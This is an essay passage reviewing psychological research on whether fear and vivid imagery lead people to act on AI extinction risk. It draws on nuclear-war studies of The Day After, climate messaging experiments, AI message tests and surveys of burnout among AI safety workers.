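Combining the two steps gives a rough estimate of what fear alone might achieve. Suppose a frightening talk about AI strengthens the audience's intentions by 0.3 standard deviations, and behaviour changes by a little over half as much, as it did in those 47 experiments. Behaviour would then change by about 0.16 standard deviations. About 55% of the time, a random member of the audience would do more than a random person who had missed the talk, a difference most organisers would struggle to notice.

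An *implementation intention* is a plan meant to help with the second step. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast it with an ordinary goal such as "I want to achieve goal X!" The plan has the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", so the person decides in advance when, where and how to act. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, gives the example of someone with a writing project who decides that whenever she sits down at her computer, she will immediately continue the manuscript. She no longer has to decide each time whether she feels like writing.

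Such a plan works rather like an alief, except that the person deliberately tries to link the situation to the response, and the link doesn't need to involve fear.

Many studies have found that these plans help. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies and more than 8,000 participants that found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations on achieving goals. A later analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

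The last condition limits what plans can do for AI risk. A plan can help someone do what they already want to do, but it won't much help someone who doesn't care. Fear can motivate people, but so can curiosity, duty, friends doing the same work and a good salary.

### Picturing one's own actions

The imagery exercises could also have a different subject. In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter's 1982 cable television experiment, about 47% of the homeowners who had imagined using the service later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits.

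In an experiment by Pham and Taylor (1999), students spent a few minutes a day in the week before an exam on one of two mental exercises. Some imagined getting a high grade and how good it would feel. Others imagined studying, including where they would sit and how they would begin. The second group studied more and did better on the exam than the first, even though imagining a high grade was presumably more enjoyable.

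Just before the 2004 American presidential election, Libby and colleagues (2007) asked registered voters in Ohio to picture themselves voting, either through their own eyes or as an observer would see them. After the election, 90% of those who had taken the observer's view said they had voted, compared with 72% of the others. The authors think the observer's view led people to see themselves as the kind of person who votes. The study was small and relied on people's own reports, so viewpoint may matter less than these figures suggest.

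The man who decided to write to his member of parliament but watched television instead could draw on all of these. He could picture himself switching off the television, opening his laptop and typing the first line. This would take the same few minutes as picturing the drinks party, and he would know what to do when he opened his eyes.

### Imagining success, and what is in the way

The forum respondent's advice to imagine success conflicts with four experiments in Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in which people who indulged in positive fantasies about the future had less energy afterwards than people who had other kinds of thoughts. In one, women who imagined looking wonderful in high-heeled shoes had lower blood pressure afterwards than women who questioned the fantasy. In another, people who imagined the coming week going ideally felt less energetic and got less done that week than people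 whose fantasies were neutral.

Kappes and Oettingen think a fantasy lets people enjoy the result without doing the work. If so, someone who spends every evening among happy people in near-perfect simulations could find it harder to open a dull spreadsheet of safety tests the next morning. This is compatible with the experiments in which imagining good events made people more patient. Someone who chooses a larger payment in six months only has to wait for it, and being relaxed probably helps with waiting.

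Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*. The person pictures what they want, then immediately pictures the main obstacle, in themselves or their situation. The order matters because they should see the obstacle as standing between them and the future they have just imagined. They tend to become more committed if they think they have a good chance of overcoming it, and to let the goal go if they think their chances are poor.

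Someone who applies this to "AI goes well for humanity" might sensibly conclude that they can't bring that about and give up. It would work better with a goal that depends mostly on them, such as finishing a course or running one test of a model's honesty. Giving up a goal can also be useful. For example, someone who realizes they will never enjoy research could stop feeling guilty about it and donate money instead.

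People can then make an if-then plan for the obstacle. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 21 studies of people using both mental contrasting and if-then planning, and found an effect on reaching goals of about 0.34 standard deviations. This method doesn't require frightening people, and its effect is close to the average effect of a fear appeal, although the experiments measured different things.

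### Example: a 10% estimate and three plans

In this invented example, the engineer still puts the risk of extinction at 10% and still feels calm, and she doesn't try to change that. She writes her reasons for the estimate on one page and decides that a 10% risk makes it worth giving up some Saturday mornings to find out whether she could help. She aims to learn within two months whether she is any good at testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

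Because she doubts that one engineer can make a difference, she first asks two people who do this work which tasks they need done, and saves their answers. Then she imagines handing over a test that they can use, and after that what is likely to stop her. She expects to sleep late, look at her phone and decide that it's pointless anyway. She writes three plans:

1. *If I have finished breakfast on Saturday, then I will sit at the kitchen table and work on the test for two hours.*
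2. *If the two hours are up, then I will send what I have to one of the researchers before I close the laptop.*
3. *If I catch myself thinking that it's pointless, then I will open their answers and do the next item on the list.*

She pictures each plan a few times, including the table, the laptop and the first file she will open. Rereading her page of reasons may give her the mild concern that the students in the tetanus study seem to have needed. After eight Saturdays she will have worked 16 hours and received comments from someone who knows the field, so she can decide whether to apply for a job there or look for another way to help.

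## Field studies and surveys on nuclear war, climate change and AI

People who campaign about nuclear war, climate change or AI hardly reduce their own danger, because the outcome depends on governments, companies and millions of other people. Researchers have used a television film, news headlines and surveys to study whether fear still makes people act when they have so little influence.

Most of these studies looked at how to persuade the public, whereas the engineer already puts the risk at 10% and wants to feel it. A message might move her even if it fails with people who have never thought about AI, or persuade them while telling her nothing new. The nuclear studies come closest to her case, because most Americans in the early 1980s already took the danger seriously.

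### A one-in-three chance of dying

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and in Chicago they put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

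People seldom worried about nuclear war, although they said it was frightening when interviewers asked. About 77% wanted a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but few had signed a petition, written to a politician or given money to a group that campaigned for one. "Most people do nothing," Fiske wrote. She compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying but rarely thinks about it and goes on with her life. Most people given that diagnosis would be very upset.

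Much of the inaction may need no special explanation. Fiske points out that most people do almost nothing political beyond voting, whatever the issue. She also found no evidence that they expected their own actions to affect the risk of nuclear war, so their action gap had the same cause as the sleepless father's.

The lack of worry may have had more to do with how people pictured the war. When researchers asked them to describe it, their answers contained about twice as much abstract material ("utter destruction") as concrete detail, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human misery. In 1983 a television network showed the human details of a nuclear war to about 100 million people. If the advice to "zoom in" is right, those viewers should have become more worried, and perhaps more active.

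### The Day After

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The film follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack. A farming family is preparing for their daughter's wedding when the missiles fall, and her fiancé burns to death on his way to her. A doctor dying of radiation sickness walks through the ruins of Kansas City to find what is left of his house. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how the public received the film, quotes the director's hope that it would "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze organised viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence warned of mass hysteria.

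The film *The Day After* had less effect than both sides expected. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film didn't change people's views of nuclear weapons or start a new movement. The only surprise was that support for President Reagan rose, as a leader's support often does in a crisis.

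A survey on the same night can't detect slower effects, but other researchers waited days or months. Fiske describes many studies, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, that found no change in the nuclear policies people preferred. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, also found no change, although the film made viewers more anxious.

The film did change what viewers imagined. They became much more pessimistic about whether there would be enough shelters, food and medical care after an attack, and whether anyone could rebuild the country. They also thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. Only some studies found that they worried more. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the weeks of argument in the press probably mattered as much as the film.

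Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) report gloomier results in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and questioned the same people afterwards. By then, they felt more passive about nuclear war, had less wish to survive one and were less confident that they personally could help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

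Schofield and Pavelchak's account conflicts with Fiske's review, which reports essentially no effect on people's confidence in their own political efforts. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film made viewers feel more threatened and less confident in those efforts, and their intentions to act still rose. Witte's theory predicts that this combination of high threat and low confidence makes people avoid the subject. But the survey can't separate the film's effects from those of the controversy around it, and it doesn't show how many people carried out their intentions.

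Few viewers seem to have done much in response to the film. Overpeck reports that ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and that most callers supported the film. The White House also received calls, which its operators needed a day to count. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information, according to Fiske, and the telephone lines for distressed viewers received few calls. Six months later, a high-school student told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, and that the film was part of the reason. Another student called it a "flop" that he and his friends had stopped discussing after a few days.

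Two facts limit what the weak results show. Most Americans already supported a freeze, so the film had little room to increase support. The film also gave viewers nothing to do. An antinuclear group with the telephone number 800-NUCLEAR had planned to advertise during the broadcast, but learned that ABC would refuse the advert then and for the next 48 hours. Most viewers were therefore in the same position as participants in the tetanus experiment who got the frightening booklet but no map to the clinic.

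The film also made some people surer of what they already thought. A television programme interviewed two families with opposite views on disarmament. One called the film propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves, and the other called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Fiske expected this, because thinking more about an issue usually strengthens the response a person already had. Vivid images of an AI catastrophe could likewise make one person campaign for a pause and convince another that their own country must build the most powerful systems first.

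### What the film did to Reagan

President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* for that day (Reagan, 1983), he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". He wrote that his reaction was "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

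The entry is good evidence that the film upset him, but much weaker evidence that it changed his mind, since he had favoured a strong deterrent before he saw it. Two days after the broadcast he said publicly that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". According to Overpeck, he still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe, and the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

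Other writers credit the film with far more. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, says the film and its aftermath made the world safer than it had been for decades. The National Interest's *In 1983, Nearly 100 Million American's Witnessed What a Nuclear War Would* repeats a speculation that the film led Reagan to pursue the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But the superpowers signed that treaty in December 1987, four years after the film aired, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader. An academic interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* says Reagan did become more conciliatory from the autumn of 1983, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but sees the film more as a reflection of its time.

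Reagan had other reasons to think about war that autumn. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. Nobody knows what he would have done if he had not watched the film on Columbus Day. Reagan is the model in the guidance document for readers writing their own catastrophe story, but his example is good evidence only that such a story depressed a president.

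If the film did influence him, he was an unusual viewer because he could order a change in nuclear policy rather than only ask for one. The same image could therefore affect the head of an AI company very differently than it would an engineer.

### The few who acted

Fiske compares two groups among the small minority of Americans who acted on the nuclear threat. Antinuclear activists wrote to members of Congress and gave money to campaigns. Survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how their families would escape.

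The activists thought about nuclear war often, on the order of minutes a day, and pictured it in concrete detail, with people screaming and buildings on fire. They also believed that citizens working together could influence the government and prevent a war, and their friends and families supported their activism. Survivalists also rated a war as fairly likely, but they believed that nobody could prevent it and that they could survive it. So they prepared for it, and they didn't report much worry.

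Both groups took the threat seriously, but they acted differently because they disagreed about what would work. An image of the catastrophe doesn't give people an idea of what would work. The activists' opinions on nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. Some studies found that the activists were more worried and angrier, but they were also less hopeless.

This is a better fit than the film studies for the advice to imagine consequences vividly. But the images may have come from the activism, because someone who goes to antinuclear meetings every week will hear a lot about burned bodies. The friends could also have come first. Since people weren't randomly assigned to become activists, the surveys can't show whether practising the images alone would have led someone to the meetings.

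### Gloomy climate messages

In a much larger experiment on climate change, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, this time with random assignment. One intervention was meant to arouse negative emotion by confronting people with the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage. Others made climate change seem closer to home, or had people write a letter to someone in a future generation.

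The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information, and effort. To measure effort, they offered people a dull task of picking out certain numbers on a screen, and had a tree planted for each page they completed.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it seem closer | 2.3% |
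| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotion | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The gloomy material increased people's willingness to share information the most, but it didn't persuade them to spend a few more minutes picking out numbers. That fits the very small effect Bigsby and Albarracín found for frightening messages about the environment and society. Several of the interventions reduced the number of trees planted. Perhaps people who had just written a letter or read a list of disasters had less patience for a boring task, or felt that they had already done their part.

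The tree task is closer to AI safety work than the sharing task is, because the engineer's Saturday sessions are slow, often dull, and unlikely to win her admiration on social media. But a task at the end of an online survey asks much less of people than a career does, and unlike the engineer, most participants probably hadn't been looking for a way to do more. Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that the benefits were largely confined to people who weren't climate sceptics, so a method that works for the engineer could still fail for people who aren't convinced of the risk.

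### Climate anxiety and action

Fear seems more closely linked to action in surveys. *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (Ogunbode et al., 2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. In 24 of the countries, people who were more anxious about the climate also did more everyday things to help the environment. They were more likely to take part in environmental activism in only 12 countries, and they had worse mental wellbeing in 31.

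Climate activism is a better comparison for action on AI risk than household changes are. A person who is anxious about the climate can fly less or eat less meat and see a small direct result, but AI risk has no obvious household equivalent. The closest is cancelling a chatbot subscription, which few people think would prevent extinction. For most people outside the field, acting on AI risk means putting pressure on companies or governments, and this kind of action had the weakest link with anxiety.

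Kühner and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change anxiety*, combined 94 studies of about 170,000 people and also found that more anxious people tended to do more about the climate and to have worse wellbeing.

None of this shows that anxiety makes people act. Suppose half the people in a survey follow climate news closely, and that this half is more likely both to be anxious and to act. Anxious people would then act more often across the whole survey, even if anxious and calm people acted at the same rate within each half.

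| | Anxious people | Of whom act | Calm people | Of whom act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the news closely | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Rarely follow the news | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Everyone | 50 | 21 (42%) | 150 | 39 (26%) |

Anxiety makes no difference to whether people act in this example, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would see that 42% of anxious people act and only 26% of calm people do, and could easily conclude that anxiety helps. The example is plausible because Ogunbode and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to climate information were more anxious.

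Action could also cause the anxiety. Someone who joins a climate campaign because a friend invited them will then hear more about floods and failed harvests, which could make them anxious. The link between climate anxiety and poor wellbeing is also hard to interpret, since a person who is anxious about everything will be anxious about the climate too and probably won't feel well.

Researchers could learn more by following the same people for a year and checking whether a rise in anxiety comes before a rise in activity. They could learn even more from randomised experiments. In the largest one, the intervention that aroused negative emotion did not increase the number of trees planted.

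### Testing messages about AI extinction

Critics often say that talk of AI extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025). Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

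The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses, which worried them more than catastrophe in every condition. This finding is useful to campaigners who fear that mentioning extinction will distract people from everything else. It doesn't show whether the readers did anything, and reading a few headlines is a much weaker intervention than the drinks party.

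Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked about action more directly. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person saw each message about three times.

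Of the six themes, jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that people can relate to their own lives.

That may be right, but the test can't show that any of the messages works. People had to choose between messages, so one had to come last even if all were effective. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 5. Most people might rank extinction lower, but a campaigner would lose very little by using it. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 6 and 0. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, and people aren't very good at predicting what will make them act.

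Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero, because people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A different message about extinction might have improved the extinction theme's score too, though that score would have had to rise a fair amount to do well.

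Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the result to people defending themselves against reminders of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. They also cite *The Day After* as a film that changed public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but the surveys from 1983 mostly contradict this claim.

Even the winning theme may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer. Many felt it was up to them to retrain. They resemble the survivalists, who prepared for a danger they didn't think anyone could prevent.

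### Leading with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over nearer harms will also reduce the risk of extinction. Public anger about what chatbots do to children, for example, might lead a government to require safety tests and independent audits, and officials could later apply those rules to more dangerous systems. They admit that the effort could end with something like an age limit for chatbots, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

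A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI described trying something similar. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction eventually, as some people become vegan for the environment and later start to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The campaigner now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about smaller matters such as a company breaking a promise.

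One person's experience with one shared post is weak evidence. But it gives some indication of whether people turn up for the campaigners' own cause, which the message test doesn't measure. An illustrator angry about copyright may want to be paid for her drawings and have no interest in pausing AI, so a message that does better in a comparison could still recruit people for the wrong campaign.

A more convincing study would send different messages to random groups and count how many people in each wrote a letter, came to a meeting and were still involved six months later. One message should be about extinction and include a specific, believable action, because the fear-appeal experiments suggest that the action matters more than how frightening the message is. In the same online discussion, someone who felt "blood chilling dread" at AI headlines said that ordinary people lose interest when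 they see no way to influence anything, a problem that a message about jobs wouldn't necessarily solve.

The engineer can't take much from the ranking either. It shows what 1,063 members of the public preferred in short messages, and she has already accepted a longer argument. If she cares more about her sister than about humanity in the abstract, that may help her feel the risk. But her 10% estimate is about extinction, so this is no reason to worry about her job instead, and work that protects jobs may do nothing to lower that estimate.

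### A post that everyone reads

Attention to AI extinction surged as Jacob Coxon's post spread after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Such surges had been rare and brief in the previous few years. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk, but stayed very low overall. A government summit on AI safety that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose with news coverage of a teenager's suicide that his family blamed on a chatbot.

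Reading or sharing a post takes almost no effort, and sharing was what gloomy material encouraged most in the 63-country experiment. Many of Coxon's readers may have been frightened, curious about why someone would leave a well-paid job, or eager to tell others that he was wrong, and the number of views can't be used to tell these reactions apart.

To find out whether the post changed behaviour, researchers would have to compare the numbers of letters to politicians, donations, new campaign group members and applications for safety jobs before and after it. They would need to repeat the comparison a few weeks later, because people thought a lot about nuclear war when *The Day After* aired but soon thought about it less.

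Readers can do a simpler version of this check on themselves. If the post shook the engineer in September, she can look through her October calendar to see whether she spent any Saturday morning differently.

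## Strain and burnout among people who work on AI risk

The engineer's trial takes eight Saturday mornings. If it goes well and she takes a job testing AI systems, she will think about the danger all day, perhaps for years. Many people in jobs like that say they are struggling, but it is less clear whether fear of AI is the reason.

### A survey of about 80 people

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking, and his team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. The median respondent picked six psychological challenges they faced from a list. Greenberg discussed the survey with Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that tackle large global problems.

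| Challenge | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

About half (52%) said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Typically, people kept doing their jobs but couldn't relax afterwards. One respondent described swinging between working as hard as possible and procrastinating while deeply burned out.

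The percentages are rough. Rodriguez's summary reports about 80 respondents, while Greenberg reports 60 to 110, depending on the question. Even with a random sample of 80, the 59% figure for burnout could easily be off by 11 points either way.

But people chose whether to answer, which could matter more. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 people, 30% of whom have had burnout. If 15% of the people who have had burnout reply but only 5% of the others do, the researchers get 45 replies from the first group and 35 from the second. They would report a rate of 56%, nearly double the true one. But people who left the field because of burnout may never have seen the survey, which would make the reported rate too low.

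The survey also had no comparison group. In a radio report for *Life Kit*, Chatterjee (2021) cites a survey of workers in more than 40 countries in which over 60% said they felt burned out often or very often during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two surveys used different questions in different years, and as Greenberg points out, "burnout" means different things to different people. Still, 59% may not be unusual for people with demanding jobs.

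Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who treat people working on existential risk, and they described a typical pattern. People often start out excited to have found something important to do. Some then feel as if they are in a constant low-level emergency, and check the news compulsively. As they stay in the field longer, more of them burn out. Therapists mostly see people who are unwell, so this pattern may be typical only of those who struggle.

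Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, even in a small way, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. A useful task might also relieve the sleepless father.

### Stress leave at the AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave because of stress. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, including some unreleased ones. According to a summary of the report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, tight testing schedules were one cause, and staff also worried about how quickly people were adopting these systems and how capable the systems were becoming.

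Babel, a Ukrainian news site, also reports that the staff on leave were getting psychological help and that four sources mentioned the testing deadlines. A former employee said specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in what AI can do, including the ability to create viruses that don't exist in nature.

Deadline pressure and worry about AI risk are hard to separate, because a more capable model takes longer to test and gives testers more to worry about. But they call for different remedies. Suppose a biochemist has five days to check a model that she thinks needs three weeks. More colleagues or a later release date would help her, however she feels about extinction. If worry about the model keeps her awake, an extra two weeks of testing might not help.

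A former employee also told the *Financial Times* that people's belief that they are working on the most important problem in the world can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management. Managers who believe this may find it easy to ask for another weekend of work, which staff who share the belief may struggle to refuse.

Kommersant adds, apparently as its own point, that when experienced testers leave or take long absences, fewer people are available to spot dangerous behaviour that automatic checks miss. Burnout among testers could therefore increase the risk they are trying to reduce.

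The report relies heavily on unnamed sources, and "several" people could be a small or large share of the institute's testers. Without the numbers, nobody can compare the institute with another government office that works to tight deadlines.

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also complained publicly about strain. In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post spread widely, says that people still at Anthropic are frightened too. He had worked there and would know some of them well, but he had just left in order to warn the public and may have talked mostly to colleagues who shared his fears.

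A resignation isn't necessarily a sign of burnout. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher left in February partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Someone who leaves because they've concluded that their employer is doing harm may be healthy and acting on their risk estimate.

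### A student who came to feel the risk

Few people have described in detail what happened when they began to feel what they believed about AI risk. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, which a student posted in 2023, gives one account. About six months earlier, the student had realised on a gut level that they would die one day, probably well before they wanted to. During the same period, their existing beliefs about AI also came to feel real.

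The student became depressed, lost much of their motivation to work, thought less clearly and got much worse at judging which causes deserved the most effort. They postponed exams, expected a somewhat lower degree mark, and ran their university's effective altruism group poorly. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of helping others.)

They cared less about helping others and more about protecting themselves. The student had believed the same things about AI before and had been willing to act on them for other people's sake. The same shift could happen to the woman with the pension if she imagined her own death.

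The student did benefit in some ways, examining their beliefs about AI much more closely and engaging deeply with some questions in philosophy. In a later comment, they said this had somewhat improved their views on AI safety. But they judged the improvement small and not worth what they had gone through.

The student gave several reasons why other people might fare better. The student had always been good at acting on beliefs they didn't feel, like the civil servant who calmly changed jobs, so they had little to gain from trying to feel them. They had a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person gets stuck on distressing thoughts, often without visible compulsions, and they advised almost everyone with this condition not to try to feel unpleasant beliefs. Other difficulties in their life had probably made them more vulnerable to depression.

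These people began to fear AI and their own death at the same time. Most of the harm could have come from facing death, which they would have had to do eventually even without AI. Someone who had already made peace with dying might feel the risk from AI and suffer much less.

The student also warned that people are probably bad at predicting how they will feel, and gave the example of Charles de Gaulle, who was shot while leading his men in the First World War and found that he had no fear of death. So readers who follow the guidance document and consider their mental health first may still guess wrong. The student's experience suggests that the effects can last for months.

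### Whether fear is the cause

The forum respondent who works full time on AI risk refused to make themselves more terrified because they expected it to burn them out. Greenberg gives a reason to think they were right. In his view, fear prepares people for drastic action in the next few minutes, so someone who stays afraid for months can't rest properly and may even digest food poorly. Frightened people also tend to push themselves too hard, then collapse.

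We can't tell from his survey how often this happens. Only 22% of respondents picked fear of death, while 59% picked burnout. Even if everyone who picked fear of death also picked burnout, nearly two-thirds of those who picked burnout did not pick fear of death. Some of them may still have been afraid of AI and reported it as "anxiety or worry", which 54% picked.

The totals also don't show how many respondents had both burnout and anxiety. Since 59% picked burnout and 54% picked anxiety, at least 13% must have picked both, but the share with burnout and no anxiety could be anywhere from 5% to 46%. Greenberg's team could find the true figure by checking the individual answers. They still wouldn't know which came first, because being exhausted and behind on work can also make someone anxious.

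People also burn out in jobs unrelated to extinction risk. Chatterjee interviewed an ambulance worker in California who worked two or three 24-hour shifts a week in 2020. After a busy summer, the worker was exhausted, made bad decisions and doubted whether she could go on. Christina Maslach, a psychologist who has studied burnout for decades, describes similar exhaustion and self-doubt, along with cynicism about the job. A psychiatrist in the same programme says that too much work and too little control over it contribute to burnout.

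*We tend to blame burnout on simply doing too much* (James, 2026) lists six areas where a poor fit between a person and their job may lead to burnout: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Someone who estimates the risk from AI at 1% could still burn out for these reasons. For example, an employee of an AI company who thinks it should slow down has a daily conflict of values, even if they never feel afraid. A researcher who has to apply for a new grant every few months has little control over their future.

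#### The comparison with academics

If ordinary working conditions explain the strain, people in similar jobs outside AI safety should report similar problems. In an online forum comment, Bene compared Greenberg's results with figures for young academics, who also work long hours and compete for status. A language model had found the figures for him.

| Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
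|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% often had imposter thoughts |
| 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% or 39%, depending on the study, had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| 29% felt hopeless or depressed | 24% or 26.5%, depending on the study, had symptoms of depression |
| 32% felt lonely or isolated | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
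| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The work–life figure comes from the journal *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students, and the 51% from its later survey of 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD). Both surveys are much larger than Greenberg's. The imposter figure comes from only 302 PhD students in Australia, and the loneliness figure from 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the pandemic.

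Few of the rows compare the same thing. A student can rank work–life balance fourth among their concerns and still sleep well. A person can also tick "anxiety or worry" on a list with much milder symptoms than those that count as clinically significant. In a meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students, 17% reached that clinical threshold. On that measure the academics may well be worse off, because Greenberg found very few people with a clinical disorder.

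So the table shows that distress can be widespread in a field where no one expects to die from what they study, but not that the two groups suffer equally. Bene also suspects that people in AI safety find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work. Someone who is tired because of a bad manager may prefer to think they are tired because humanity's future depends on them.

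Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If the two groups are about equally distressed anyway, the commenter argued, something else must be distressing people in AI safety, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

Bene replied that many jobs in AI safety aren't secure at all. He cited an estimate that organisations in the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only three to five months, or less. If the average is three months, those places add up to about 560 years of work, or roughly one year on a fellowship for every two in an ordinary job. (The 1,100 is probably too low, so the true share may be smaller.)

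People often move from one temporary position to another. Of 647 former fellows, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The sample is tiny, but if someone in that group was losing sleep, the cause could easily have been worry about paying rent.

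The reply weakens the argument that AI safety must have some special source of distress, but it doesn't rule out fear of extinction as a contributor. Nobody has published a breakdown of Greenberg's results by type of contract. If people with permanent jobs turned out to have nearly as much burnout as people on three-month fellowships, insecure work would look like a less important cause.

#### Stakes that make it hard to stop

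A belief in high stakes can exhaust people without frightening them. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work feels like enough. A calm person could feel this as strongly as a frightened one. If an extra hour of work might slightly reduce the chance of extinction, people have to justify going to the cinema in a way they wouldn't in most jobs.

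A participant in a 2026 summer residency for people in AI safety said that people in the field in the San Francisco Bay Area talk about AI safety over lunch, go home to housemates who work on AI, and see the same people at evening events. One resident, who had been fairly sure they wanted a career in the field, burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even where hours aren't the longest, because the moral stakes make it harder to stop thinking about work.

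Belief in the risk and working conditions both contribute to the strain. People work late because they think the work matters, and nobody around them thinks it odd. Wanting admiration may add to this. Rodriguez admits she wants to work hard partly so that others will admire her, and Greenberg thinks a community that values doing good can end up competing over who pushes themselves hardest.

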